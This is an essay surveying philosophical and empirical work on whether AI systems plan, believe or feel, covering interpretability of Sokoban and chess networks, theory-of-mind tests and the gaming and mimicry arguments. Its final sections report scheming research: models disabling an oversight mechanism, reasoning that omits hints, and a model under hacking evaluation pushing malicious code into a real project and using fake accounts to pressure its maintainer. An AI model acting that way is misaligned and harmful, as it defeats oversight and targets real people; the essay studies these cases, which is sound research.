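Dennett responded differently to an early version of Block's argument in 1978. He proposed that a system is intelligent only if it also avoids an exponential explosion, in which each additional step multiplies the resources it needs. Block replied that this is a condition on inner processing, so Dennett was conceding his point. He also found the condition ambiguous. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, humans may fail, since our brains may only postpone it, but if postponing it is enough, some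 version of the table may pass. Shieber thinks the condition is reasonable, because it amounts to requiring that a system has not simply memorised its replies. That seems right, but the condition makes intelligence depend on more than behaviour.

### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Some researchers have argued that agency itself, and not only belief, depends on how an observer describes a system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues consider four features that many accounts of agency require, and argue that each depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of choices about how to describe the system:

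- A boundary. A thermostat could be the device on the wall, or that device together with the boiler.
- Being the source of its own actions. Whether an action starts inside the system depends on where the boundary is and which events count as causes.
- A goal. Any object has the trivial goal of doing whatever it does, so one needs a principle that says which goals count.
- Adaptation. A system that changes its behaviour may be adopting a new rule, or following one fixed rule that takes its past into account.

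Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, uses a similar idea to compare six fields of research. Hallgren treats features such as memory and strategic reasoning as parts of a model. Researchers include a feature when it improves the model's predictions enough to justify the added complexity. For example, economists who study people's choices in games need to include some strategic reasoning, whereas evolutionary biologists can often explain how a population changes by modeling individuals that follow simple rules.

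Hallgren uses the slime mould to illustrate the approach. A control theorist may see feedback loops, a developmental biologist may see many cooperating parts with local goals, and a cognitive scientist may see no agent at all. Hallgren concludes that none of these frameworks is simply wrong, because each is useful for different purposes.

But Hallgren also says that they make different predictions, and some of those predictions can be wrong. The cognitive scientist in this example expects purely reactive behaviour with no integration over time, yet Reid describes moulds that slowed down when a regular burst of cold air was due. The equation that Hallgren gives for the control theorist is

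dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the amount of mould in segment i of the maze, ρᵢ* is its target, and the sum is over the neighbouring segments. Hallgren says this model predicts rapid convergence on the best path. But if every segment has the same target, they all end up equally full, and if the targets are higher near food, the mould thins out gradually along every corridor. Nothing in the equation makes the mould abandon a longer route, as it does in the model where flow widens the tubes. So even if observers are free to choose a framework, the mould's behaviour limits which ones will work.

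Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. Agency would then no longer be an objective feature that science might detect.

One reply is that something can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the track but not relative to the seat, and once we have chosen a frame, the passenger's speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, whether a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room is a matter of fact once we have said what belongs to the thermostat and which temperature counts as its goal.

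Kagan and colleagues may also need a frame, because whether a device changes its rules or only its state can depend on how one describes the device, as with the memristor.

The comparison with speed is limited, however, because physicists have exact equations for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, which explain why observers disagree. Nothing comparable yet exists for agency. Until it does, two researchers who choose different boundaries or goals may be unable to tell whether they disagree about the system or only about how to describe it. This would be especially troubling if the system's moral status depended on the answer.

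### Ethical behaviourism

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that people can decide how to treat a system without knowing what is going on inside it. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, he defends ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like beings that we agree have significant moral status, we should give it the same status. On this view, we should treat a robot that acted in every respect like a dog in pain as we should treat the dog.

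Danaher argues that behaviour has to be sufficient grounds for believing that others have feelings, because we have no direct access to those feelings. If it were not, we would have no adequate grounds for our treatment of other people and animals either. This is a claim about evidence, not about what pain is, and the feeling itself may still be what matters morally. He counts observable brain activity as behaviour in a broad sense, but thinks we trust it as a sign of feeling only because it accompanies the right outward behaviour.

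Block's machine does not refute this as directly as it refutes a definition of intelligence, because evidence can be good even if it could conceivably mislead. The case is harder if we find out about the table. Suppose a machine has been pleading with us not to switch it off, and its makers then show us the list of pleas and how it selects them. Its outward behaviour has not changed, but we have learned something that seems to matter.

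Jilles Smids (2020) criticises Danaher along these lines. The best reason to think that a robot has feelings is that feelings would explain its behaviour better than anything else, so we need to know what else could explain it. If engineers designed a robot to wince because customers like robots that wince, its wincing is weaker evidence of pain than a dog's. Smids concludes that we should also consider how a robot came about and what it is made of. This fits Sober's argument from common ancestry, which supports inferring from our own case that other people have minds, but not that machines do.

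Danaher could reply that design and evolution both only explain how a behaviour arose. Natural selection also favoured crying in babies because it affects their parents, and babies still feel distress. This is a good reason not to treat every designed behaviour as fake. But we have evidence of babies' distress besides their crying, including their similarity to us, and the machine's table is evidence that it can produce its pleas without feeling distress.

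An ethical behaviourist can also appeal to the harm that mistakes can do. Long and colleagues point out that people were slow to accept evidence that animals are welfare subjects, partly because industries depended on using them. A behavioural standard might prevent the same mistake with AI systems. But Long and colleagues also think that mistakes about AI systems could do grave harm in either direction. It would therefore not be enough to give the benefit of the doubt to every system that behaves convincingly, since people could end up sacrificing real interests for a system that has none.

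Henry Shevlin (2021), like Danaher, compares new systems with beings that already have moral status, but he compares their cognitive mechanisms instead of their performance alone. On his proposal, a robot dog deserves a dog's moral consideration to the extent that it shares the mechanisms behind a dog's behaviour. This would exclude Block's table, which shares no such mechanisms with Aunt Bertha. Applying the proposal would also require deciding how similar two mechanisms have to be and finding out which ones the robot has.

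## Neural networks that play Sokoban and chess

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers can record all these numbers, change any of them and run the network again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a rat or a chimpanzee. They have done this to find out whether networks that play Sokoban and chess well are planning.

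### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost if that corner is not a target. Pushing a box onto one target may also block the only corridor to another. Someone who plays well therefore seems to be looking ahead. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving Sokoban on boards of unlimited size.

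Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 four-box levels. Its memory is a grid with a set of numbers for each part of the board, and the network updates it several times before each move. The training was model-free, meaning that the network had no simulator or planning program. It learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step. It might have learned to plan anyway, or just learned many good immediate responses, such as avoiding corners.

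Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist approach" and tested for abilities that a planner should have. The network solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen before, and did only slightly worse with seven boxes than with four. The researchers also made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, to give it more time to compute before it moved. This raised its success on a harder set of levels by about 5 per cent, while a simpler network did not improve.

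These results are consistent with planning, but good rules of thumb would also work on new levels, and many processes improve with time without planning, as the slime mould's tubes do. In the Sokoban network, the extra updates might just have let information about a distant wall spread across the grid. Guez and colleagues avoided defining planning by a network's inner workings. They asked whether such a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. Its moves alone would not show whether such a network was planning.

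### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same kind and examined its internal workings in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them.

They began with probes, which are simple statistical models that predict some fact from a network's inner numbers. One probe predicted whether the player would step onto a given square again and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and which way. Each gave the five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never) a score:

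score of answer k = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer of the memory stores for the square, and wₖ is a list of weights the probe learns for that answer.

A probe's success can be misleading. The trained network always makes the move it scores highest, so the board and the network's fixed connections determine its future moves, and a powerful enough probe could compute them itself. Bush and colleagues therefore kept their probes simple and trained others on the board alone for comparison. They scored the probes with F1, which is 1 if a probe finds every push in a given direction with no false alarms. When the probes could use a three-by-three patch of squares, those reading the middle layer of the memory scored about 0.93 for each direction, and those reading the board scored about 0.41. The network had apparently done most of the computation needed to predict the pushes.

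The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. They also became more accurate while the network stood still. In one set of levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor and lost the level. The network could solve at least half of these levels without a pause when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed a three-step pause when it was 14 squares long. During the pause, the route in its memory grew backwards from the far end, and the network's first push changed when the route reached the entrance. The route's growth explains why longer corridors took more time, which the network's behaviour alone could not explain.

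### Changing the plan

A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. If the network doesn't use the plan that the probe reads, changing that plan should make no difference to its moves.

Bush and colleagues changed it by adding the probe's own weights to the memory:

g′ = g + wₖ

They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which one box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction where the long route began. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

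| Route changed | Weights added | Success, layer 1 | Success, layer 2 | Success, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to divert it, but the probe's weights worked far more often. Bush and colleagues could also improve the network's play, which a mere disturbance is unlikely to do. The network failed all 200 levels in another corridor set unless it had extra time, but it solved some of them without extra time when the researchers wrote the right first steps into its memory.

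Research on language models shows why this second stage matters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that establishing planning requires showing that a model's representation of a future word causes it to produce that word, not just that the word can be decoded. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that strong signs of planning in a model's inner activity did not guarantee that the model used them. The study looked for a stored plan at the line break, and interventions found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used one there.

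Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested another network of the same design on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing a box's planned direction worked 49 per cent of the time on average. Many of the failures were changes that would have got the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Changing the *player's* planned direction worked only 7 per cent of the time. The plan may therefore consist mainly of box movements, with the player's path worked out to fit. This is hard to reconcile, though, with how easily Bush and colleagues redirected the player in their simpler levels.

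Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the network sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, which loses points and makes no progress on the board. The plan in its memory improved faster during these circles than at comparable times, and making the network wait six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The network had learned to circle to gain time for computing, though this would have looked like a defect to someone watching only its moves.

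### Whether the network compares alternatives

The interventions show that the network has a plan and acts on it, but planning also requires working out the consequences of more than one option. Bush and colleagues describe cases where the network first planned an obvious route that would have blocked a corridor, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. They interpret this as a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that the network holds several plans at once or assigns a value to each, and found neither. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate complete plans and then pick the best.

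Tracing the network's connections has narrowed this disagreement. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that some connections encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. These connections extend a route one square at a time. When the route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so a different route can form. The network therefore rejects some routes because of where they lead, before any box has moved. This seems enough to count as planning, although it is cruder than comparing finished plans. It also differs from the slime mould's process, in which every rejected route is a physical, fluid-filled tube.

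This evidence has limits. The examples of the network revising its plans come from hand-made levels, and in some of these, a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, but the network kept its old plan. The network's grid-shaped memory also suits Sokoban unusually well. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

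### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search program and studied the network that proposes moves. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers.

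They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for instance with one piece removed. Then they copied the activity at a single square from the altered run into the original one, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. Patching the square where White's *second* move would land had an average effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the altered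 square and the square where the first move lands, would have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a connection that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first's. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, and setting it to zero could reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

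Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead, so their results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's computation into simpler parts and finds signs that it works on several considerations in parallel.

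Look-ahead can also operate without determining the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. The network showed the same signs of look-ahead on these puzzles as on the ones it solved. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

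Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. In a separate, more general set, the same change led it to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 it had previously solved. Some of the puzzles that the unadjusted network failed were checkmates in two. An examiner who saw only its moves could have concluded that it could not look even that far ahead, and someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism could have wrongly predicted that it would play the checkmate.

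### Grandmaster-level chess "without search"

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to play chess at grandmaster level without a search program. The network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, an engine that does search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. "Amortized" planning means doing the heavy computation during training so that the network can approximate the result quickly in play.

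Chess has far too many positions for the network to have memorised a move for each. It might judge positions by their general features, or it might have learned to work through future moves internally. "Without search" means that no outside program tries out moves and scores the results. The phrase doesn't rule out look-ahead inside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that this network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may look ahead too. *Chessformer* (2026) has since made Leela's network stronger without search, but the improvement could come from better judgement or deeper look-ahead. To find out whether this network looks ahead, researchers would need to do the same kind of probing and intervention on it.

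### When an agent must contain a world model

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in
- what follows an action depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change
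- the agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other
- the agent can take on many different goals, each a combination of up to n simpler ones, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who knows only the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

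√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 1/2 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals.

In the proof, the agent has to choose between two goals. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes lights a lamp. The agent can aim for the lamp to light at most k times in 100 presses, or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, we can infer from its choices alone that the lamp lights roughly 70 per cent of the time.

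Short-sighted agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes, are exempt. An agent with two buttons that is trying to light the lamp on the next press only has to know which one is more likely to work. It would press the left button whether the chances were 90 and 60 per cent or 30 and 20 per cent, so its choice does not reveal the probabilities. For such an agent, n is 1 in the formula, which then puts no limit on the error.

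*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state. The original theorem does not cover the Sokoban network, because the network has one fixed goal and can make moves it cannot undo. The evidence that this network contains part of a world model comes from examining its internals.

### World models, planning and belief

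The theorem does not show that general agents plan. Richens and colleagues extract the model from the agent's choices alone, so any two agents that make the same choices contain the same model in their sense. A table like Block's, with a good action stored for every state and goal, could meet the theorem's conditions without working out any consequences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing one. Containing a model in this way is a weaker condition than having an inner representation that the agent consults to predict what an action will do. A table for a rich environment would be impossibly large, so a real agent that met the theorem's conditions there would probably need something more compact, but the theorem does not specify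 what.

Whether such a model counts as belief depends on one's view of belief. An interpretationist has good reason to say it does, since the best way to predict an agent that achieves so many goals is to assume it knows what its actions do. A functionalist would also ask whether the model changes when the facts change. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes an environment with fixed probabilities and so applies even to an agent that would keep pressing a broken button forever.

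The Sokoban network comes closer to having beliefs, because its memory changes as the board changes and altering that memory alters what it does. But it has nothing like a desire that could change while its beliefs stayed the same. Its only input is the board, and rewards affected it only during training. If the researchers began to penalise it for putting boxes on targets, it would keep putting them there until they trained it again. So in a devaluation test it would look like a rat pressing a lever out of habit, even though it plans the route of every box.

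## Language models that pass psychological tests

The Sokoban network learned from rewards and never saw a person play, so it can't have copied its plans from people. A language model, however, starts from human behaviour, because developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly written by people. They then train it further, for example by rewarding answers that people like or that turn out to be right. The finished model can chat, describe its feelings and pass tests that psychologists devised for children.

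If a child says "Sam thinks the biscuits are in the tin, but they aren't", this is good evidence that the child has some grasp of what Sam thinks, because children without that grasp rarely say such things. A language model might produce the same sentence because people with that grasp have written thousands like it. Its initial training rewards any process that yields human-like text, including processes people don't use, so we would expect such text whether or not the model thinks as people do.

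### The gaming problem

Google's language model LaMDA became famous in 2022 for a plea not to be switched off. In an essay that YFile (2023) quotes, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch use this plea to illustrate what they call the gaming problem. Gaming happens when a non-sentient system uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

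Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, develops the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A marker, such as a cry or a report of pain, is evidence of sentience only if sentient beings are more likely to show it than other things are.
2. Human text is full of information about which markers people find convincing.
3. A system that learns from this text, and whose objective is to continue it plausibly or to please users, will tend to reproduce those markers whether or not it is sentient.
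4. In such a system, the markers are therefore little or no evidence of sentience.

A simpler case shows why the third step matters. Engineers at Imperial College London built robotic patients whose faces show pain when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robots only convert pressure into expressions, and nobody who knows how they work thinks they suffer, though an uninformed visitor might be horrified.

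Any single marker of sentience is weak evidence, so researchers who study animals look for many different ones. Suppose a marker appears in 90 per cent of sentient creatures and 10 per cent of others. Observing it multiplies the odds of sentience by nine, and observing five independent markers like it multiplies them by 9⁵, or about 59,000. But if a system trained on human text would show each marker 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was sentient, the odds stay the same however many markers are observed. Fish and insects don't pose this problem because they have no information about what people find convincing.

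Birch imagines asking a model for a soldering iron advertisement and instead getting a complaint that the model is miserable and wants to be recognized as a person. Birch would count this as weak evidence of sentience, but would still suspect that the complaint came from a hidden instruction or a goal such as keeping the user talking.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a test designed to prevent gaming. They would keep an AI system away from human writing about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, then ask it about those ideas, which should come easily to a being that has experiences. Birch objects that a language model needs so much text to learn to talk that nobody could remove every relevant passage. Schneider later suggested testing ordinary models too, provided that their inner processing resembles that of a conscious animal. But evidence of such processing would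 be impressive by itself, so the questions would add little. Birch concludes that researchers should look for signs of experience below the level of behaviour, much as others have looked for plans inside game-playing networks.

The gaming problem is most serious when the test is whether a system *expresses* something, and less serious when the system has to give a correct answer that an examiner can check. A model can easily imitate how people talk about being good at algebra, but this won't help it solve a new equation.

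### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, state the worry more generally, using the biological idea of mimicry. The viceroy butterfly looks like the poisonous monarch, so predators that have learned to avoid monarchs also avoid viceroys. The viceroy has its pattern because of how predators react to the resemblance, whether or not it is poisonous itself. In general, a mimic has a visible feature because an audience takes that feature, in the original, as a sign of something else.

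Their argument has two premises:

1. When something is a mimic, its visible feature is not normally enough reason to infer the underlying feature that accompanies it in the original.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic the visible signs of consciousness.
3. So we cannot infer that these systems are conscious from signs that would normally indicate consciousness in a human.

The first premise follows almost directly from what mimicry is. It is compatible with a mimic having the underlying feature anyway, as a viceroy butterfly may be toxic to some predators. But anyone who claims that the viceroy is toxic needs evidence other than its wing pattern.

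The second premise is easy to accept for a toy that says "hello" when a child turns it on. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models have the same structure. A model says that Sacramento is the capital of California because human writers have said so and because a human reader will understand it. Different texts would have led to a different answer, even if the world were the same. They conclude that we can't even infer that the model *knows* what the capital is, so the argument applies to knowledge as well as consciousness.

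This test by itself is too strict. Someone who has never been to California and learned its capital from an atlas would also give a different answer if the atlas had been different, yet we would say that this person knows the capital. Schwitzgebel and Pober's better point is that the first stage of training rewards only a match with human text, whereas a child who repeats a new word for an object normally does so because they have understood what the word refers to.

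Later training, however, can reward a model for being correct or for completing a task. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that models trained this way are no longer pure mimics, but think most of their human-like behaviour still comes from the first stage of training. They add that their argument would not apply to a system trained mainly by acting in the world and succeeding or failing. The second premise therefore becomes weaker as developers rely more on training that rewards success, and it may already be weaker for the code a model writes than for what it says about its feelings.

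*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues, much as Danaher does, that someone who doubts whether a flawless mimic is conscious should have the same doubts about other people, unless the doubt rests on something besides behaviour. For Schwitzgebel and Pober, as for Smids, it also rests on how the system came about. Finding a banknote in the tray of a photocopier is a good reason to doubt it, even if it looks perfect. They claim only that a system's history affects what we are entitled to conclude about its consciousness, not that it determines whether the system is conscious. Other people are not mimics in this sense, and they share our ancestry, which Sober thinks supports inferring their minds from our own.

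They are more generous than Sober about extraterrestrials. They assume that beings capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If only humans and a few others were conscious, we would be remarkably lucky. They therefore recommend assuming that such aliens are conscious unless there is a specific reason for doubt, such as evidence that the aliens are mimics. They would not extend this assumption to a robot that behaved just as well if its makers had modelled it on us.

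### When imitation requires the real thing

Imitating something well enough may require being able to do it. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose two eight-digit numbers to multiply, and no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of the answers. A model that reliably gave the right product without a calculator would have to be working it out somehow, even if it was trained only to match what people write.

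Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this possibility. They say that a machine like Block's table of conversations could never evolve, because the obvious way to behave reliably as though you have long-term memory is to have it. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) raises the further possibility of finding that an AI system's mimicry relies on mechanisms functionally equivalent to those in the human brain.

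Whether a mimic acquires the real feature depends partly on how hard its audience is to fool. The toy only has to please a child. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that only a godlike observer would be strict enough to require the real feature. But a language model is judged first by its training process rather than by a person. Training scores the model's predictions word by word over a vast range of texts, including proofs, chess games and stories, so it can penalise errors that few readers would notice. When the next word depends on a calculation or on what a character knows, training pushes the model to keep track of such things.

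That pressure does not guarantee strong equivalence, because a model may do these things differently from people. It also acts only on what affects the text. If two possible models would write exactly the same things but only one would feel anything, training could not favour the one that feels. The reply is therefore much stronger for abilities such as memory and reasoning than for consciousness, unless those abilities can't exist without consciousness.

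### Stories about false beliefs

Stories in which a character is mistaken are a good test of such an ability. To continue them correctly, a model has to keep what the character saw separate from what really happened, as the apes watching Kong and the man in the green shirt had to. In a typical story, someone finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and can't see inside. The model has to say what the person thinks is in the bag.

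The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in February 2023 that a version of GPT-3 from the previous November solved 93 per cent of such problems, about as many as nine-year-old children. In a later version of the study, Kosinski wrote 40 new problems, each consisting of eight stories. Some of these were controls in which the character was not mistaken, for example because the label was accurate. A model had to get all eight right to solve a problem, which someone guessing between two answers would do at most once in 256 problems. The same version of GPT-3 solved only 20 per cent. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds.

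Tomer Ullman, also a psychologist, had meanwhile made small changes to the stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so anyone looking at it would see popcorn. The GPT-3 model still predicted that the character would believe it contained chocolate. It also failed when the character could not read the label. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, since a system that understood the original story should also get the transparent-bag version right.

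In 2024, however, Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues found that models did well on the altered stories if the text stated that a person looking at a transparent container recognises what is in it. Failures without that statement may have come from a lack of common sense about transparent containers rather than an inability to represent beliefs.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues published the results of giving a wider set of tests to several models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, a visitor tells a friend who has just moved house that the curtains are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 tended to reply that there was not enough information to say whether the visitor knew. It did well when the researchers asked which was more likely, so its low score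 seemed to come from excessive caution. LLaMA2 beat the human participants at first, but further tests suggested that its high score came from a tendency to say that people did not know things.

In another 2024 study, Yuling Gu and colleagues tested whether models that can identify what a character knows can also predict what the character will do. For example, a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside doesn't know about the mould and will presumably pay for it. GPT-4o was usually right about what such characters knew, but predicted their behaviour correctly only 49.5 per cent of the time. Adding its own answer about what the character knew to the prompt, and instructing it to reason about this, raised the figure to 93.5 per cent.

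These models date from 2022 to 2024, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so their failures do not show what a 2026 model cannot do. If a current model answers the transparent-bag question correctly, this counts against the idea that it merely recognises the familiar story, but only if its training data did not include the altered version. Ullman's examples have been public since 2023 and may well be in that data, so an examiner would need to write new ones.

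Even a model that passed every newly altered test might be tracking what each character has had access to, without representing anyone's beliefs. Povinelli raised the same logical problem about chimpanzees. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued in 2025 that researchers disagree about these tests partly because they have not settled whether a model should match human behaviour or the computations that produce it.

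### Lessons from ape language

A false-belief test at least has a right answer, whereas claims about what a model *intends* often rest on a striking transcript. Similar evidence led researchers in the 1970s to think that apes could learn language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares that episode with recent research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

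Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as a newly invented phrase. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla, Koko, had learned more than 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes.

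Terrace then recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and analysed the signs statistically. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as the owner of a horse called Clever Hans had unknowingly shown it when to stop tapping out the answer to a sum. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and used only *give*, *orange*, *me*, *eat* and *you*, in no grammatical order. Nim had probably learned that making a lot of relevant signs brought the orange sooner. Washoe's "water bird" could likewise have been separate signs for the water and the bird.

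Summerfield and colleagues identify four things that went wrong: excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers too attached to their apes, reliance on anecdotes without controls, and no clear account of what would count as language or what else might explain the signs. They see similar weaknesses in research on scheming.

In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal such as improving public transport "at all costs", then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism to achieve the original goal. This shows that they were capable of doing so, but it shows less about their propensity, meaning how readily they would do it without being pushed. The instruction may have prompted the behavior, much as the trainers' cues prompted Nim's signs. Testing this would require comparing the same situation with and without the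 forceful wording.

In other experiments, researchers slipped a hint about the right answer into a question. The models often switched to that answer, but the reasoning they wrote before answering mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. The written reasoning may simply be an incomplete record of what affects the answer. Some people took the omissions as a sign of concealment, but a model would be hiding something only if it had the hint "in mind" when writing.

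Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the possibility of scheming. They point out that human text contains many examples of deception for a model to copy, and that training with poorly chosen rewards often produces unintended goals. Imitation may also be dangerous in practice, because a model that copies a fictional character by disabling its oversight has still disabled it. The comparison with apes matters more for predicting what the model will do next, since a system that wants to escape oversight should look for other ways to do it, while one that is continuing a familiar plot may not.

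### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, a year later, researchers at the same organisation, the UK AI Security Institute, were testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. During the test, the model tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

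One explanation for the attack is that the model believed the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by taking a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the code, and adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was live. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on with the task while another program simulated the responses so that nobody was at risk.

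The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was outside the limits of the test and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The reasoning is like the devaluation test on rats. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have reduced the attacks. It didn't, so either that belief did not drive the attacks or the evidence did not change the belief while the model was working.

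It can be rational to say that an act is harmful and then do it. A burglar, for example, may know that burglary harms people but care more about the money. But an agent like that would not need to tell itself that the victims were imaginary, as Mythos 5 often did, usually for poor reasons. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

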